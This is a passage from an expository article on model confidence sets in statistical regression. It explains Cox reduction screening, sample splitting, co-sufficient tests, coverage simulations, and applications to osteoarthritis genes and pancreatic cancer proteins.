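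Lewis and Battey note that the complete set also includes any other small subset that passes. With a limit of three variables, 301 subsets contain variable 2, and many of them would probably survive, because adding a noise variable to an acceptable subset rarely makes it unacceptable. Subsets without any of the near-copies would not survive, because the expected δ for {4} is about 300, and even five of the other 22 variables together leave it above 200. A reader of the complete list could tell that the response needs at least one of variables 1, 2 and 3, but not which.

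### Which false models survive

A false model survives if its variables can jointly reproduce the signal, however wrong its coefficients are. Lewis and Battey prove a general version of this for linear and logistic regression, among others. If the part of the signal that a subset misses shrinks to zero fast enough as the sample grows, the test keeps the subset with a probability approaching 1 − α, the same as for the true model. The average size of the set is then at least 1 − α times the number of such subsets. If each of three signal variables had nine near-copies, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 subsets with one variable from each group, all fitting about equally well.

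More data can remove the false models, because δ grows in proportion to the number of observations. In the simulation, the 1% test would need roughly 2,000 observations to reject {2} in 95% of samples. It would need about half as many if the encompassing model contained just the three near-copies. The other 22 variables add nothing to the signal, but they add chance variation to the test statistic, which makes the missing part of the signal harder to detect.

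Zheng and colleagues work out when the test can be expected to remove every subset that lacks a signal variable. In their simplest case, the data are n measurements of p independent quantities, most of which have a mean of zero, and a model is a list of the quantities taken to have nonzero means. Here δ is n times the sum of the squared means that a model omits. As the sample grows, every model in the set will include all the quantities with nonzero means if the smallest of those means is larger than some multiple of √(p/n). If the effects are smaller, some wrong models remain in the set. They also correct an error in the corresponding condition of Ferrari and Yang, and prove that their own general condition cannot be substantially weakened. A model outside the set has probably missed some key terms, according to *Model selection confidence sets for time series models*.

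### When no subset passes

The confidence set is empty if the test rejects every subset within the size limit. When the assumptions hold, this can happen only if the test wrongly rejects the true model, which it does with probability α. An empty set at the 1% level is evidence, at the same level, that at least one assumption is false. Battey and Reid (2026), in *Induced replication and the assessment of models*, describe the logic of such tests as a statistical analogue of proof by contradiction. The analyst supposes that a model is true, works out what the data should look like, and rejects the model if the actual data are too extreme. If the test rejects every small model, the analyst has reason to doubt that any of them is true.

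Many weak effects would produce this result. Suppose that 25 uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, all have a coefficient of 0.3, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 observations. Any subset of up to three variables leaves out at least 22 others, so its δ is around 200 or more. The test statistic for a triple would average about 220, against a 1% cut-off of about 40, so the set would be empty in practically every sample.

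The size limit allows the set to be empty. Zheng and colleagues include the full model by default, since it fits as well as itself, so their set always has at least one member. If that set contains only the full model and others nearly as large, then no short explanation fits as well as the full model, which is also what an empty set means under a size limit.

Finding some members does not show that the encompassing model is adequate. The F-test and the likelihood-ratio test compare a small model with a larger one, and both models may be poor. If the response depends mainly on an unmeasured quantity unrelated to the measured variables, that quantity adds to the error, and small subsets can pass while explaining very little. If the unmeasured quantity is correlated with dozens of measured variables, each can partly substitute for it. Every small subset may then fit worse than all the variables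 together, and the confidence set can be empty even though the response has a single cause.

### The best model and the true model

Econometricians use an almost identical name, the model confidence set, for a list with a different purpose. In *The Model Confidence Set*, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) start from a fixed list of candidates and a measure of loss, such as squared forecasting error. They test whether all the candidates have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, they remove a poor performer and repeat the test on the rest, stopping the first time it does not reject. In large samples, the remaining candidates include all the best ones with probability at least 1 − α.

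This procedure does not require any candidate to be true, which makes it useful to forecasters. In one application, Hansen and colleagues compared 25 regressions for the interest rate set by the US central bank. The data did not narrow the list much, but every remaining regression included the previous period's interest rate. The result applies only to those 25 regressions. The procedure never removes the last candidate, so the set cannot be empty. Lewis and Battey point out that if all the candidates fit equally poorly, the set will contain several of them. In the example with 25 weak effects, if the procedure were given only subsets of up to three variables, it would keep at least one of those subsets.

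*Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) constructs a similar set from cross-validation. In the simplest version, the analyst fits every candidate on one part of the data and records its prediction errors on the rest. The analyst then tests whether any rival predicts better than each candidate by more than chance would explain, and keeps the candidates for which the test finds no such rival. In large samples, the resulting set includes the best-predicting fitted model with probability at least about 1 − α. It always includes the usual cross-validation choice, because no rival predicts better on the test data, so this set is never empty either. For the more common version, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, Lei could give only a partial justification. *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (2022) later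 supplied the missing theory.

The best predictor and the true model can differ. In Lewis and Battey's set-up, the true model {1, 2} requires estimating one more coefficient than {2} does. With fewer than about 50 observations, the error from estimating that extra coefficient would outweigh the benefit of including variable 1, so {2} would predict better on average. A set that covers the best predictor would then not need to contain {1, 2}. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, places the sets of Hansen and colleagues and of Ferrari and Yang in one tradition of finding the models with predictive risk indistinguishable from the minimum. That description fits Hansen and colleagues' sets, but Ferrari and Yang's guarantee concerns the true model.

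The two aims converge in large samples when the true model is among the candidates. Lei proved that, in classical linear regression, the smallest model in his set is the true one with probability approaching one as the sample grows, provided that α shrinks slowly. In simulations with 16 candidate models, choosing the smallest model in the set often gave too few variables with 40 observations, but it was correct every time with 320 or more. Ordinary cross-validation did not improve with more data. Lei's sets tended to be smaller than sets built with F-tests once the sample was moderately large, except when the errors were both large and heavy-tailed.

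### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian analyst gives each subset a prior probability and updates it with the data. The analyst then lists the most probable subsets until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%. This list is a credible set of models. Given the priors, the analyst can say that the true subset is in this particular list with 95% probability, which is how many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

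The near-copies x₁ and x₂ show how much the priors can matter. Suppose exactly one of them has an effect, each is equally likely beforehand to be the one, and the analyst uses the same wide prior for either coefficient. Inner products of 5.00 and 4.96 then give probabilities of about 55% for {x₁} and 45% for {x₂}, and the credible set contains both. If the analyst had thought x₁ 20 times as likely as x₂, the probability of {x₁} would be about 96%, and the credible set would contain only {x₁}. The data favour x₁ only slightly, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior.

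If we repeatedly draw samples from one true model, a 95% credible set need not contain that model 95% of the time. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025) write in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* that, to their knowledge, researchers have established only that the probability of containing it approaches one as the sample grows. They add that analysts cannot use flat priors for the coefficients, a common default elsewhere, because comparing subsets requires informative priors. Their method accepts partial prior knowledge, such as the belief that the model is sparse, and produces sets with the stated coverage in finite samples under those assumptions.

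Geneticists also use "credible set" for a list of variables instead of a list of models. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025), which deals with genetic variants whose correlations often exceed 0.99, defines it as a set of variables that very probably includes at least one with a real effect. The credible set {1, 2, 3} therefore means that at least one of the three variables very probably matters, whereas {1, 2, 3} in a confidence set of models is a single regression that uses all three.

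## Screening thousands of variables without spoiling the test

Lewis and Battey tested every small subset of 25 variables, but an analyst with thousands of variables cannot do the same. A thousand variables have more than eight trillion subsets of up to five. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because when there are more variables than people, the regression on all the variables can leave a residual sum of squares of zero, and the F statistic then has no meaning.

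The analyst first cuts the thousands of variables to a few dozen or fewer, a step called reduction. The remaining variables form the encompassing model, and the analyst tests subsets of them against it. With 15 variables left, only 4,943 subsets contain one to five variables. But the reduction may discard a signal variable, and then none of the subsets is the true model. Even if the reduction keeps every signal variable, the later test may reject the true model too often, because both steps use the same data.

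### Cox reduction

In 2017, Cox and Battey proposed a screening method, which Lewis and Battey call Cox reduction. It assesses each variable in several small regressions, alongside different other variables each time. A real effect should show up in most of these regressions. A noise variable that correlates with a signal variable should lose its apparent effect when both are in the same regression. The layout of the regressions resembles one that the statistician Frank Yates introduced in 1936 for plant-breeding trials.

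For 1,000 variables, the method works as follows:

1. The analyst numbers the variables and places the numbers at random in the cells of a 10 × 10 × 10 cube.
2. The cube has 300 lines of ten cells: 100 rows, 100 columns and 100 "corridors", which run from front to back. The analyst fits a least squares regression to the ten variables in each line. Every variable lies on three lines, so it appears in three regressions and has 27 different companions in all.
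3. From each regression, the analyst selects the two variables with the most significant effects. A variable survives the first round if at least two of its three regressions select it.
4. The analyst places the survivors at random in a square and fits a regression to each row and each column. A variable survives this second round if it is significant at a strict level, such as 0.1%, in at least one of its two regressions.

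The analyst can leave variables already known to be important, such as a patient's age, out of the cube and include them in every regression. After the second round, the analyst can also check whether squares or products of the surviving variables seem to matter, and add any that do to the encompassing model.

Battey and Cox advise against lines of more than about 15 variables, because correlations among the variables in a line make the estimates less precise. In the worst case, an average correlation of r among k variables multiplies the variance of an estimate by about 1 + (k − 1)r. With ten variables and an average correlation of 0.1, the variance can nearly double. A cube of side 15 holds 3,375 variables, so studies with more variables need a four-dimensional arrangement and an extra round.

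Selecting two variables from each regression lets many noise variables through. If none of the 1,000 variables had an effect, each would have a 20% chance of being in the top two of its ten and about a 10% chance of being selected at least twice, so about 100 would survive the first round. Selecting only the top variable would cut this to about 28. Battey and Cox still prefer to select two, because extra noise variables mainly add computing time, but a lost signal variable cannot be recovered. They also considered selecting every variable above a significance threshold, but found that this lets through more noise variables for the same chance of keeping a signal variable.

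Battey and Cox also proved that a lenient first round followed by a strict second one keeps more signal variables than the reverse order. Suppose a signal variable has a 90% chance of passing each lenient regression and a 60% chance of passing each strict one, independently. It must pass two of three regressions in the first round (the cube) and one of two in the second (the square). With the lenient round first, it passes both rounds with probability 0.97 × 0.84, or about 0.82. With the strict round first, the probability is 0.65 × 0.99, or about 0.64. The lenient-first order also keeps more noise variables.

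### The chance that relevant variables survive

Lewis and Battey worked out how often the random arrangement could cause the first round to lose a relevant variable. They count as relevant both the signal variables and the noise variables that correlate with them. They treat the data as fixed, so the only randomness comes from the arrangement. Let m be the number of relevant variables and k the side of the cube. If the sample is large enough and every relevant variable has a clear correlation with the response, the first round keeps all m with probability at least

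1 − m(m − 1)(m − 2)(k − 1)² / ((k³ − 1)(k³ − 2)).

For a cube of side 10 and ten relevant variables, the fraction is 720 × 81 / (999 × 998), or about 0.06, so the bound is about 0.94. The probability is high because only other relevant variables can push a relevant variable out of the top two, and ten variables among 1,000 cells rarely share a line. The bound is also very cautious, because a variable can be lost only if two of its three regressions each contain at least two stronger relevant variables. With ten relevant variables, fewer than one arrangement in 8,000 makes that possible.

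The assumption of a clear correlation matters more than the bound. A signal variable may not meet this assumption if its effect is weak or hidden by other variables.

The bound does not cover the second round, where relevant variables are in the same regression much more often. In a 10 × 10 square, each of ten relevant variables shares a row or column with 1.6 others on average, compared with 0.24 in the cube. This is intended, because a near-copy of a signal variable looks important on its own, and testing the two together can expose it. However, a signal variable can look unimportant next to its near-copies, and the second round may then discard it.

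### Shuffling the cube again

An analyst can rerandomize, which means shuffling the variables into new positions and repeating the reduction. The data stay the same, so any change in the list of surviving variables comes from the arrangement. If the lists differ a lot, the reduction is probably too strict.

Hoeltgebaum and Battey (2020), in *HCmodelSets*, simulated data on 70 people and 1,000 variables, five of which were signal variables. These five had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and with three noise variables. One arrangement left 19 variables and another left 13. Ten variables were on both lists, including all five signal variables.

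In the preprint of the same paper, Hoeltgebaum and Battey (2019) applied the method to the survival times of 240 lymphoma patients with 7,399 genetic measurements each. The first arrangement left 17 variables and the second left 20, with ten in common. They built a confidence set from the first list, and variable 3824 appeared in 72% of its models, more than any other variable, but it was not on the second list. Its place on the first list therefore depended partly on the random arrangement, which a reader could not have known from the first analysis alone.

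Lewis and Battey suggest repeating the shuffle many times and keeping only the variables that survive in, for example, at least half of the runs. The analyst adjusts the second-round significance level until the list is fairly stable. If no level gives a stable list of manageable size, Lewis and Battey take this as a warning against using the method on those data. They consider this warning an advantage over the lasso, which has no arrangement to shuffle. But a stable list can still be wrong, because some signal variables drop out in every arrangement.

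The software for the method, also called *HCmodelSets*, is a package for the statistical language R. It supports several types of model, including linear regression, generalized linear models such as logistic regression, and the standard model for survival times (Hoeltgebaum, 2023). The package automates the reduction, the check for squares and products, and the final tests, but users must choose significance levels and divide the data themselves. Version 1.1.3 came out in March 2023, before Battey and colleagues published their alternative to dividing the data.

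### Using the same data twice

A reduction tends to keep noise variables that happen to fit the errors in the data at hand. An encompassing model built from them fits those data better than it should, so the true model looks poor by comparison and the test rejects it too often.

Suppose, for example, that there is one signal variable, 999 unrelated noise variables and a known error variance of 1. If the analyst picks a noise variable in advance and adds it to the true model, the residual sum of squares falls by more than 6.63, the 1% cut-off, in only 1% of samples. But with 999 noise variables to choose from, about ten would each reduce it by more than that in a typical sample. An analyst who keeps the signal variable and the best-fitting noise variable, and then tests the true model against the model containing both, will reject the true model almost every time, even though the test's nominal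 error rate is 1%.

Cox reduction does less damage because it does not select variables purely for fit, but the damage is still serious. Battey and Cox simulated 100 observations of 1,000 variables. One was a signal variable with a coefficient of 1, and one noise variable had a correlation of 0.9 with it. The errors had a standard deviation of 1. The reduction kept the signal variable in practically all of the 500 simulated data sets, but tests at the 1% level gave coverage of only 0.57 instead of 0.99.

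The size of the problem depends on the setting. With five signal variables and the same coefficient, coverage was between 0.95 and 0.98. But it was only between 0.00 and 0.07 when Hoeltgebaum and Battey simulated survival times for 150 patients, with a single signal variable and some of the survival times only partly observed.

According to Battey and colleagues, the problem is worst in logistic regression. With thousands of variables and few people, some small groups of noise variables separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases perfectly by chance. If the reduction keeps such a group, the encompassing model predicts every response in the sample correctly. The test then rejects the true model unless that model also separates the cases perfectly.

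### Splitting the sample

The simplest remedy is to reduce the variables using data from some people and test the models on data from others. Noise variables that fit the first group's errors by chance are no more likely than other noise variables to fit the second group's. In Battey and Cox's simulation, using 70 observations for the reduction and 30 for the tests raised the coverage from 0.57 to 0.99. The average number of false models in the set also rose, from 6.8 to 15.7, partly because tests on 30 observations can rule out fewer models than tests on 100.

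This guarantee applies only if every signal variable survives the reduction, which is less likely with fewer observations. When Battey and Cox lowered the coefficient from 1 to 0.6, the signal variable survived in 96% of samples with all the data but in 74% with 70 observations. Coverage after splitting was also 74%, so nearly all the failures came from the screening rather than the tests.

Lewis and Battey propose a more efficient way to split the data. They use 30% to 40% of the people for both the first round and the final tests, and everyone else for the second round. A noise variable has to look important in two separate groups to reach the final tests. Those tests reuse the first round's data, but the second round removes many of the noise variables that fitted the errors of the first group.

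### Testing a model on the part of the data it does not use

In 2025, Battey and colleagues proposed a different solution that uses all the observations for both the reduction and the tests, but avoids comparing a subset with the encompassing model. For each subset, they separate the information in the data into a sufficient part, which estimates the model's parameters, and a leftover part, which they call co-sufficient. If the model is right, the co-sufficient part follows a known distribution that does not depend on the parameters. The analyst rejects the model if this part looks extreme under that distribution. The test involves no larger model, so it does not matter how well the encompassing model fits.

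The separation is geometric in linear regression with normal errors. The responses of n people form a vector in n dimensions, which a regression on d variables splits into two perpendicular vectors, the fitted values and the residuals. The fitted values determine the coefficients, and the length of the residual vector determines the estimate of the error variance. Only the direction of the residual vector remains, so it is the co-sufficient part. If the model is right, the residuals are pure noise, and every direction in the remaining n − d dimensions is equally likely. If the model omits a signal variable, the residual vector tends to lean towards the part of the signal that the model cannot reproduce.

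A single direction cannot show such a lean, because no direction is surprising when all are equally likely. The analyst therefore needs at least two, and creates them by adding random noise to the responses, a step that Battey described in a 2026 seminar as inducing replication. Let Y be the vector of responses and σ the standard deviation of the errors. The simplest version draws a vector L of n independent standard normal numbers and forms two artificial copies:

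Y + σL and Y − σL.

Each copy has the same mean as Y and twice the error variance. The copies are also independent of each other. Both contain the original errors, which contribute σ² to their covariance, but the added noise has opposite signs in the two copies and contributes −σ², so the covariance is zero.

The analyst then regresses both copies on the subset and measures the angle between the two residual vectors. If the model is right, the angle is usually close to 90 degrees, and its cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − d). With 100 observations and three variables, a correct model gives an angle below about 80 degrees in only 5% of samples. If the model omits part of the signal, both residual vectors contain the omitted part, so the angle tends to be smaller. The average cosine is then roughly δ / (2(n − d) + δ), where δ is the noncentrality, the amount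 of signal the subset misses.

The method extends to more than two copies, which makes wrong models easier to detect. However, the copies are independent only if the analyst uses the right σ, and in practice the analyst has to estimate it. Battey and colleagues select variables on one group of people, estimate σ² on another, swap the groups and combine the two estimates. With small samples, errors in this estimate make it risky to use many copies.

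The analyst can also test a model using the length of its residual vector. If the model is right, its residual sum of squares divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − d degrees of freedom. If the model omits some of the signal, this ratio tends to be too large. Battey and colleagues call this the ancillary test, because the distribution of the length does not depend on the coefficients. It is more sensitive than the angle test to errors in the estimate of σ². The residual sum of squares of a correct model is also a measure of σ², so it cannot be fully independent of an estimate of σ² from the same data.

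### Coverage and the length of the list

Battey and colleagues compared these tests in simulations with 400 variables, including three signal variables that were correlated with one another and with seven of the noise variables. They used a single round of Cox reduction on a 20 × 20 square to cut the 400 variables to at most 15. They then tested all subsets of up to five variables at the 5% level, so the coverage should have been 0.95. For sample splitting, they used 60% of the observations for the reduction and 40% for the tests.

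The table gives each method's coverage, with the average number of models in the set in brackets. The naive test is the F-test against the encompassing model with no correction for using the data twice, and the co-sufficient test is the version with two copies.

| Observations | Coefficients | Correlation | Naive test | Split sample | Co-sufficient test | Ancillary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
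| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 (4) | 0.49 (1,485) | 0.94 (3,097) | 0.90 (2,320) |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 (54) | 0.93 (1,200) | 0.97 (2,863) | 0.90 (1,747) |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 (53) | 0.96 (248) | 0.94 (620) | 0.83 (200) |
| 120 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.41 (31) | 0.94 (77) | 0.96 (332) | 0.86 (124) |

The naive test produces short lists that look precise but usually omit the true model. With weak signals and 100 observations, it leaves four models on average, and the true model is among them in only 2% of samples.

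Sample splitting also does badly in that setting, mostly because it leaves fewer observations for the reduction. All three signal variables survived the reduction in only 51% of samples when it used 60 observations, compared with 94% when it used all 100. When all three survived, the split-sample test kept the true model about 96% of the time. The co-sufficient test reached coverage of 0.94 largely because its reduction could use all 100 observations.

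The drawback is that the set is large, with about 3,100 models out of at most 4,943. A subset that omits one of the three signal variables has a δ of about 24 in this setting, so the average angle between the residual vectors is about 84 degrees, which is too close to 90 for the test to reject the subset reliably. When the coefficients are 1 and there are 120 observations, the average angle for such a subset is about 71 degrees, and the set shrinks to 332 models.

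The F-test has an advantage here because it checks for missing signal only among the other survivors, at most 15 variables, whereas the co-sufficient test checks every direction at once. This explains why, with strong signals and 120 observations, splitting achieves nearly the same coverage with 77 models instead of 332. Battey and colleagues conclude that the much shorter lists from splitting justify small errors in coverage, but that the co-sufficient test is more useful when samples are small and signal variables might not survive the reduction.

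They also repeated the comparison with a lasso in place of Cox reduction, with λ small enough to select up to 15 variables. The lasso kept the signal variables slightly more often in the weakest setting, but the naive test had coverage of 0.00 in all four settings, and the average set was empty. The lasso selects the variables that best fit whatever the model has not yet explained, including the errors, so the encompassing model fits much too well. A reader would conclude that no sparse model fits, although one had generated the data.

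The lasso sometimes keeps fewer signal variables than Cox reduction, since it tends to drop near-copies. Hoeltgebaum and Battey simulated five signal variables with coefficients of 0.6 and correlations of 0.9, using 70 observations for the reduction. Cox reduction kept all five in 98% of samples, and the lasso kept all five in 57%.

All the results in the table are for linear regression, where the F-test is exact even with 40 observations. For other kinds of regression, the likelihood-ratio test relies on a large-sample approximation, and splitting the data leaves few observations for it. In the simulated survival data, with 100 patients for the reduction and 50 for the tests, coverage ranged from 0.86 to 0.95 instead of the intended 0.99. Battey and colleagues expect the co-sufficient approach to have a larger advantage in such cases, but its details have to be worked out for each type of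 model, except when the response is positive and its logarithm is normally distributed. The linear method then works directly.

### Signal variables that the screening misses

No test can help if the reduction drops a signal variable, and correlations between signal variables can cause this even when their effects are strong. Lewis and Battey demonstrated this with real measurements of 4,088 genes from 71 samples. They scaled every gene to a standard deviation of 1 and generated an artificial response from genes 1852, 3862 and 4088, each with a coefficient of 2. Gene 1852 had correlations of −0.73 and −0.72 with the other two.

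When gene 1852 increases by one unit, its own effect raises the response by 2. But the other two genes tend to fall by 0.73 and 0.72 units at the same time, which lowers the response by 2.90. A regression on gene 1852 alone therefore gives a slope of

2 − 2 × 0.73 − 2 × 0.72 = −0.90.

The gene's real effect is positive and exactly as strong as that of each of the other two signal genes, but it seems weak and negative because the gene's correlation with the response is only about −0.33, compared with about 0.75 for each of the others. Its effect would become clear in a regression that included both of the other signal genes. But the first round of Cox reduction groups it with a random handful of the 4,088 genes, which will almost never include them both.

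Lewis and Battey tried three reductions: Cox reduction with rerandomizing, the same with their alternating division of the sample, and marginal screening, which simply keeps the variables with the strongest individual correlations with the response. Each kept 15 variables. Gene 1852 survived in practically none of the 500 simulations with any method, and stronger signals did not help. They also tried two other groups of three signal genes. The table shows how often the confidence set contained the true model, with tests at the 1% level:

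| Signal genes | Marginal screening | Cox reduction, rerandomized | Cox reduction, rerandomized and split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that cancel | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several noise genes with stronger correlations with the response | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Nearly uncorrelated with one another | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The table shows that the best reduction depends on correlations with the signal variables, which an analyst cannot identify in advance. Lewis and Battey chose these groups to expose the methods' weaknesses, so the table does not show how common such failures are in practice.

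When the effects cancelled, the sets still contained about 2,900 to 4,300 models on average. Lewis and Battey point out that such a list can still identify models that fit the data equally well. But none of those models includes gene 1852, and a reader could not tell from the list that the gene is missing.

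## What a reader can learn from a large set

Nobody can usefully read several thousand models, but a few counts can summarize them. The analyst first calculates the share of models that contain each variable. If a variable is in nearly all of them, the other variables that survived the reduction rarely make up for its absence. The analyst then checks which variables are more common in the models that lack a given variable, since these may be substitutes for it. A variable that appears in no model may have failed the tests or been dropped in the reduction, before any test.

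### Osteoarthritis genes in about 700 models

Battey and Cox describe an analysis of 129 people, 105 with osteoarthritis and 24 without, with about 50,000 genetic measurements per person. The analysis narrowed these to 17 genes, added four interactions (products of two variables that let the effect of one depend on the level of the other), and tested small logistic regressions built from these 21 terms. The rounded proportions in the results imply a list of a little over 700 models, of which 32 lack the gene ESYT2 and 41 lack LTBP1.

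Battey and colleagues reduce this list to four numbers. One variable is in 96% of the models and a second is in 94%. A third variable is in 78% of the models that lack the second, and only 1% of all the models have neither the second nor the third. The three variables are ESYT2, LTBP1 and COL9A2. The table shows how often these and five other genes appear:

| Gene | Share of all models | Share of the models without LTBP1 |
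|---|---|---|
| ESYT2 | 96% | 100% |
| LTBP1 | 94% | 0% |
| PRR5L | 75% | 54% |
| RP11-542K23.10 | 61% | 98% |
| NDEL1 | 61% | 7% |
| SERTAD1 | 31% | 66% |
| COL9A2 | 29% | 78% |
| WDR20 | 22% | 66% |

COL9A2 looks like a substitute for LTBP1 because its share rises from 29% to 78% when LTBP1 is missing. RP11-542K23.10 is even more common in those models, but it is common in the rest of the list too. NDEL1 almost disappears without LTBP1, so it seems useful mainly alongside LTBP1. However, the second column describes only 41 models, many of which probably differ by a single added gene. The table also shows that every model on the list contains ESYT2, LTBP1 or both, which the 96% and 94% alone do not establish.

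All 17 genes appear in at least 8% of the models, so the only genes that appear in none are the tens of thousands that the reduction discarded. Their absence is weak evidence against them. Battey and Cox also warn that, with yes-or-no responses, the method finds well-fitting models but not all of them, and that it needs changes to offer theoretical guarantees. The 700 models therefore have no reliable coverage probability.

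A single selection would have been one line of this list. The first model that Battey and Cox print contains ESYT2, LTBP1, PRR5L, NDEL1, a gene identified only by its number, and the interaction between PRR5L and NDEL1. Someone who saw only this model would learn that five genes are associated with osteoarthritis. They would have no reason to trust ESYT2 more than NDEL1, although 39% of the models exclude NDEL1, and they would not learn about COL9A2. If the researchers had published one of the 41 models without LTBP1, the reader would probably have concluded that LTBP1 did not matter.

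Hoeltgebaum and Battey compare their confidence set of models with a lasso selection in their analysis of lymphoma survival. They set λ low enough for the lasso to select 17 variables. These included variable 6134, which is in 70% of the models in the confidence set, but not variable 3824, which is in 72%. The lasso also left out variable 3814, which they single out because almost all the models contain 3814, 6134 or both.

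### Why a share of models is not a probability

The statement "96% of the models contain ESYT2" means that ESYT2 is in 96% of the subsets that the tests did not reject. This share would also be the probability that ESYT2 has an effect only if the list were certain to contain the true model and every model on it were equally likely to be true. The tests don't establish either condition. They only divide subsets into rejected and not rejected, so a subset that barely passes counts as much as one that fits almost perfectly.

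The share also depends on how many substitutes each variable has. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well. One is A with B, and the other is C with any one of ten near-copies of D. The list then has 11 models. C is in ten of them, a share of 91%, and A is in one, a share of 9%, although both explanations fit equally well.

The limit on subset size changes the shares even when the data stay the same. Suppose the true model is a pair among 15 surviving variables, and the tests keep every subset containing the pair and reject all others. With a limit of three variables, the set has 14 models, and each noise variable is in one of them, or 7%. With a limit of five, the set has 378 models, and each noise variable is in 79, or 21%.

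The lymphoma results show how much an analyst's choices can matter. The software added both variables of any interaction in a model, so every model with the interaction between 3824 and 6134 contained both. Among the models without it, only 24% contained 3824 and 20% contained 6134. Hoeltgebaum and Battey kept the interaction for illustration, and they write that including one should require much stronger evidence. The overall shares of 72% and 70% are therefore high largely because of a term that they would not normally have included.

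The paper also advises caution in reading its table of substitutes. It describes variables 3814 and 6134 as rarely occurring together, but the proportions in the table imply that about a quarter of the models contain both. The two can sometimes replace each other, but they are not alternatives the way two near-copies are.

Some researchers use "confidence set" for a list of weighted models. *Understanding Loneliness in Adolescence* compares several models of how extraversion and neuroticism combine to predict loneliness. Each model receives an Akaike weight, which is higher for better fit and lower for extra coefficients. The weights add up to one, and the set consists of the models with the largest weights, added in order until their total exceeds 95%. The total weight of the models that contain a variable measures its support in a way that takes fit into account, but only relative to the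 candidates the researchers chose to compare. A confidence set of models in Cox and Battey's sense has no such weights, so the share of its models that contain a variable describes only the list.

### Proteins and pancreatic cancer

Few published studies have applied these sets to practical questions. Battey and colleagues cite two from epidemiology, one on pancreatic cancer and the other, by Prosser and colleagues (2026), on the causes of lameness in ewes.

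In the cancer study, *Circulating proteins and risk of pancreatic cancer* (2022), Kartsonaki, Pang and colleagues measured 92 proteins in stored blood from 1,233 Chinese adults, 610 of whom later developed the disease. When they tested the proteins one at a time, more than a dozen were associated with risk. They then used Cox and Battey's approach to look for combinations. Every subset it identified included ANGPT2 and MCP3, and the separate tests had already picked out most of the other proteins in the subsets. After adjustment for factors such as age and smoking, a level of either protein one standard deviation higher was associated with a more than 25% increase in risk.

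ANGPT2 and MCP3, the two proteins that appeared in every subset, added little to prediction. Kartsonaki and colleagues measured prediction with a C statistic, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of people by risk. A model with the known risk factors scored 0.767, and adding the two proteins raised this to 0.770. For diagnoses within the first year, a different pair of proteins raised the score from 0.845 to 0.888. The researchers concluded that several proteins are associated with a later diagnosis and that their clinical value needs further investigation. They based their main conclusions on the separate tests and used the subsets as supporting evidence.

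*Immune Markers and Risk of Pancreatic Cancer in the European EPIC Cohort* later tested the same panel of 92 proteins in 406 European patients and 406 matched controls. Eight proteins were associated with risk, but ANGPT2 and MCP3 were not among them, and none of the eight associations remained after correction for the number of tests. The Chinese result may still be right, since the European study was smaller, drew on a different population and did not build a confidence set. But a variable can be in every model in a set because of something particular to one sample. The models are all fitted to the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

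### Choosing the next experiment

A list of rival models can help a researcher decide which data to collect next, because new observations can distinguish between two models only where their predictions differ.

Suppose that two variables have a correlation of 0.99 and only the first has an effect. In ordinary data, the second can reproduce all but about 2% of the variation that the first causes, so each new observation provides little evidence about which is responsible. An experiment that varies the two independently removes this overlap, and each observation from it provides as much evidence as about 50 from the original study. If an experiment is impossible, researchers can look for unusual people in whom one variable is high and the other is low.

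For osteoarthritis, the counts give a reason to compare LTBP1 with COL9A2. A further sample of typical patients might leave both in the list, whereas a study of people in whom the two genes diverge would have a better chance of separating them. An experiment showing convincingly that ESYT2 has no effect would leave only 32 of the 700 or so models, but one confirming an effect would hardly shorten the list. A clear result for SRFBP1, which is in 53% of the models, would remove about half the list either way. A shorter list is not always clearer, though, because many of the models removed may be minor variations on the same explanation.

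Subject knowledge can sometimes settle a question without new data, but it does not help to choose between LTBP1 and COL9A2. Battey and Cox list the known functions of the 17 genes and highlight those that earlier research had linked to bone disease. They note links to inherited skeletal disorders for both LTBP1 and COL9A2, so a biologist might take both seriously. Subject knowledge can also mislead, because anyone who looks up 17 genes is likely to find a plausible story for several of them. And because the patients already had osteoarthritis, the regressions cannot show whether a gene's activity contributed to the disease or resulted from it.

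### Whether a set is more honest than one model

Reporting a set of models is arguably more honest than reporting one, because it does not imply that there is only one explanation when the data cannot support that claim. When researchers report one model and don't mention alternatives, readers naturally assume that the data support only that model. If hundreds of others passed the same test, that assumption is false, even if every coefficient in the published model is correct.

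Honesty also depends on how researchers describe their result. Researchers who call a lasso selection "one of many subsets that may fit" have not misled anyone, although readers still cannot see the alternatives. But if they claim 95% coverage for a confidence set that came from a test that used the same data twice, they can mislead readers badly, because the set looks complete and readers may take it as evidence against every model it leaves out.

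A large confidence set of models can show a reader how limited the data are, even if, as critics commonly object, it is too large to act on. *Some Perspectives on Inference in High Dimensions* (Battey and Cox, 2022) discusses a simpler problem that can also produce a very large set. A researcher has one measurement of each of two quantities, both with a standard error of 1, and wants the ratio of the second quantity to the first. If the measurements are 10 and 5, the 95% confidence region for the ratio runs from 0.30 to 0.74. If they are 0.5 and 1, the region includes every possible ratio, because the first quantity could easily be zero. Battey and Cox call this result "not a vacuous statement" but a strong warning about the limitations of the data.

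The same answer applies only partly to a confidence set of models. A researcher who learns that the data cannot separate 3,000 models has learned that no single one can be trusted and that more data are needed. That is of little use to someone who hoped to find out which genes matter. The analyst can avoid some of the length by starting with the smallest models, as Ferrari and Yang advise. In the example with a true pair among 15 variables, 377 of the 378 models are that pair with noise variables added. When the data are weak, though, many different small models pass, and no summary can supply the missing information.

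A confidence set also depends on assumptions about sparsity and model form, and its stated coverage is unreliable if they fail. Reading a lasso selection as the true explanation requires the same assumptions, but a confidence set can at least come out empty when something is wrong. This advantage is limited, because a set can look normal even when every model in it omits an unmeasured cause. In that case, readers may find a long list of models more convincing than a single model, although it is no more reliable.

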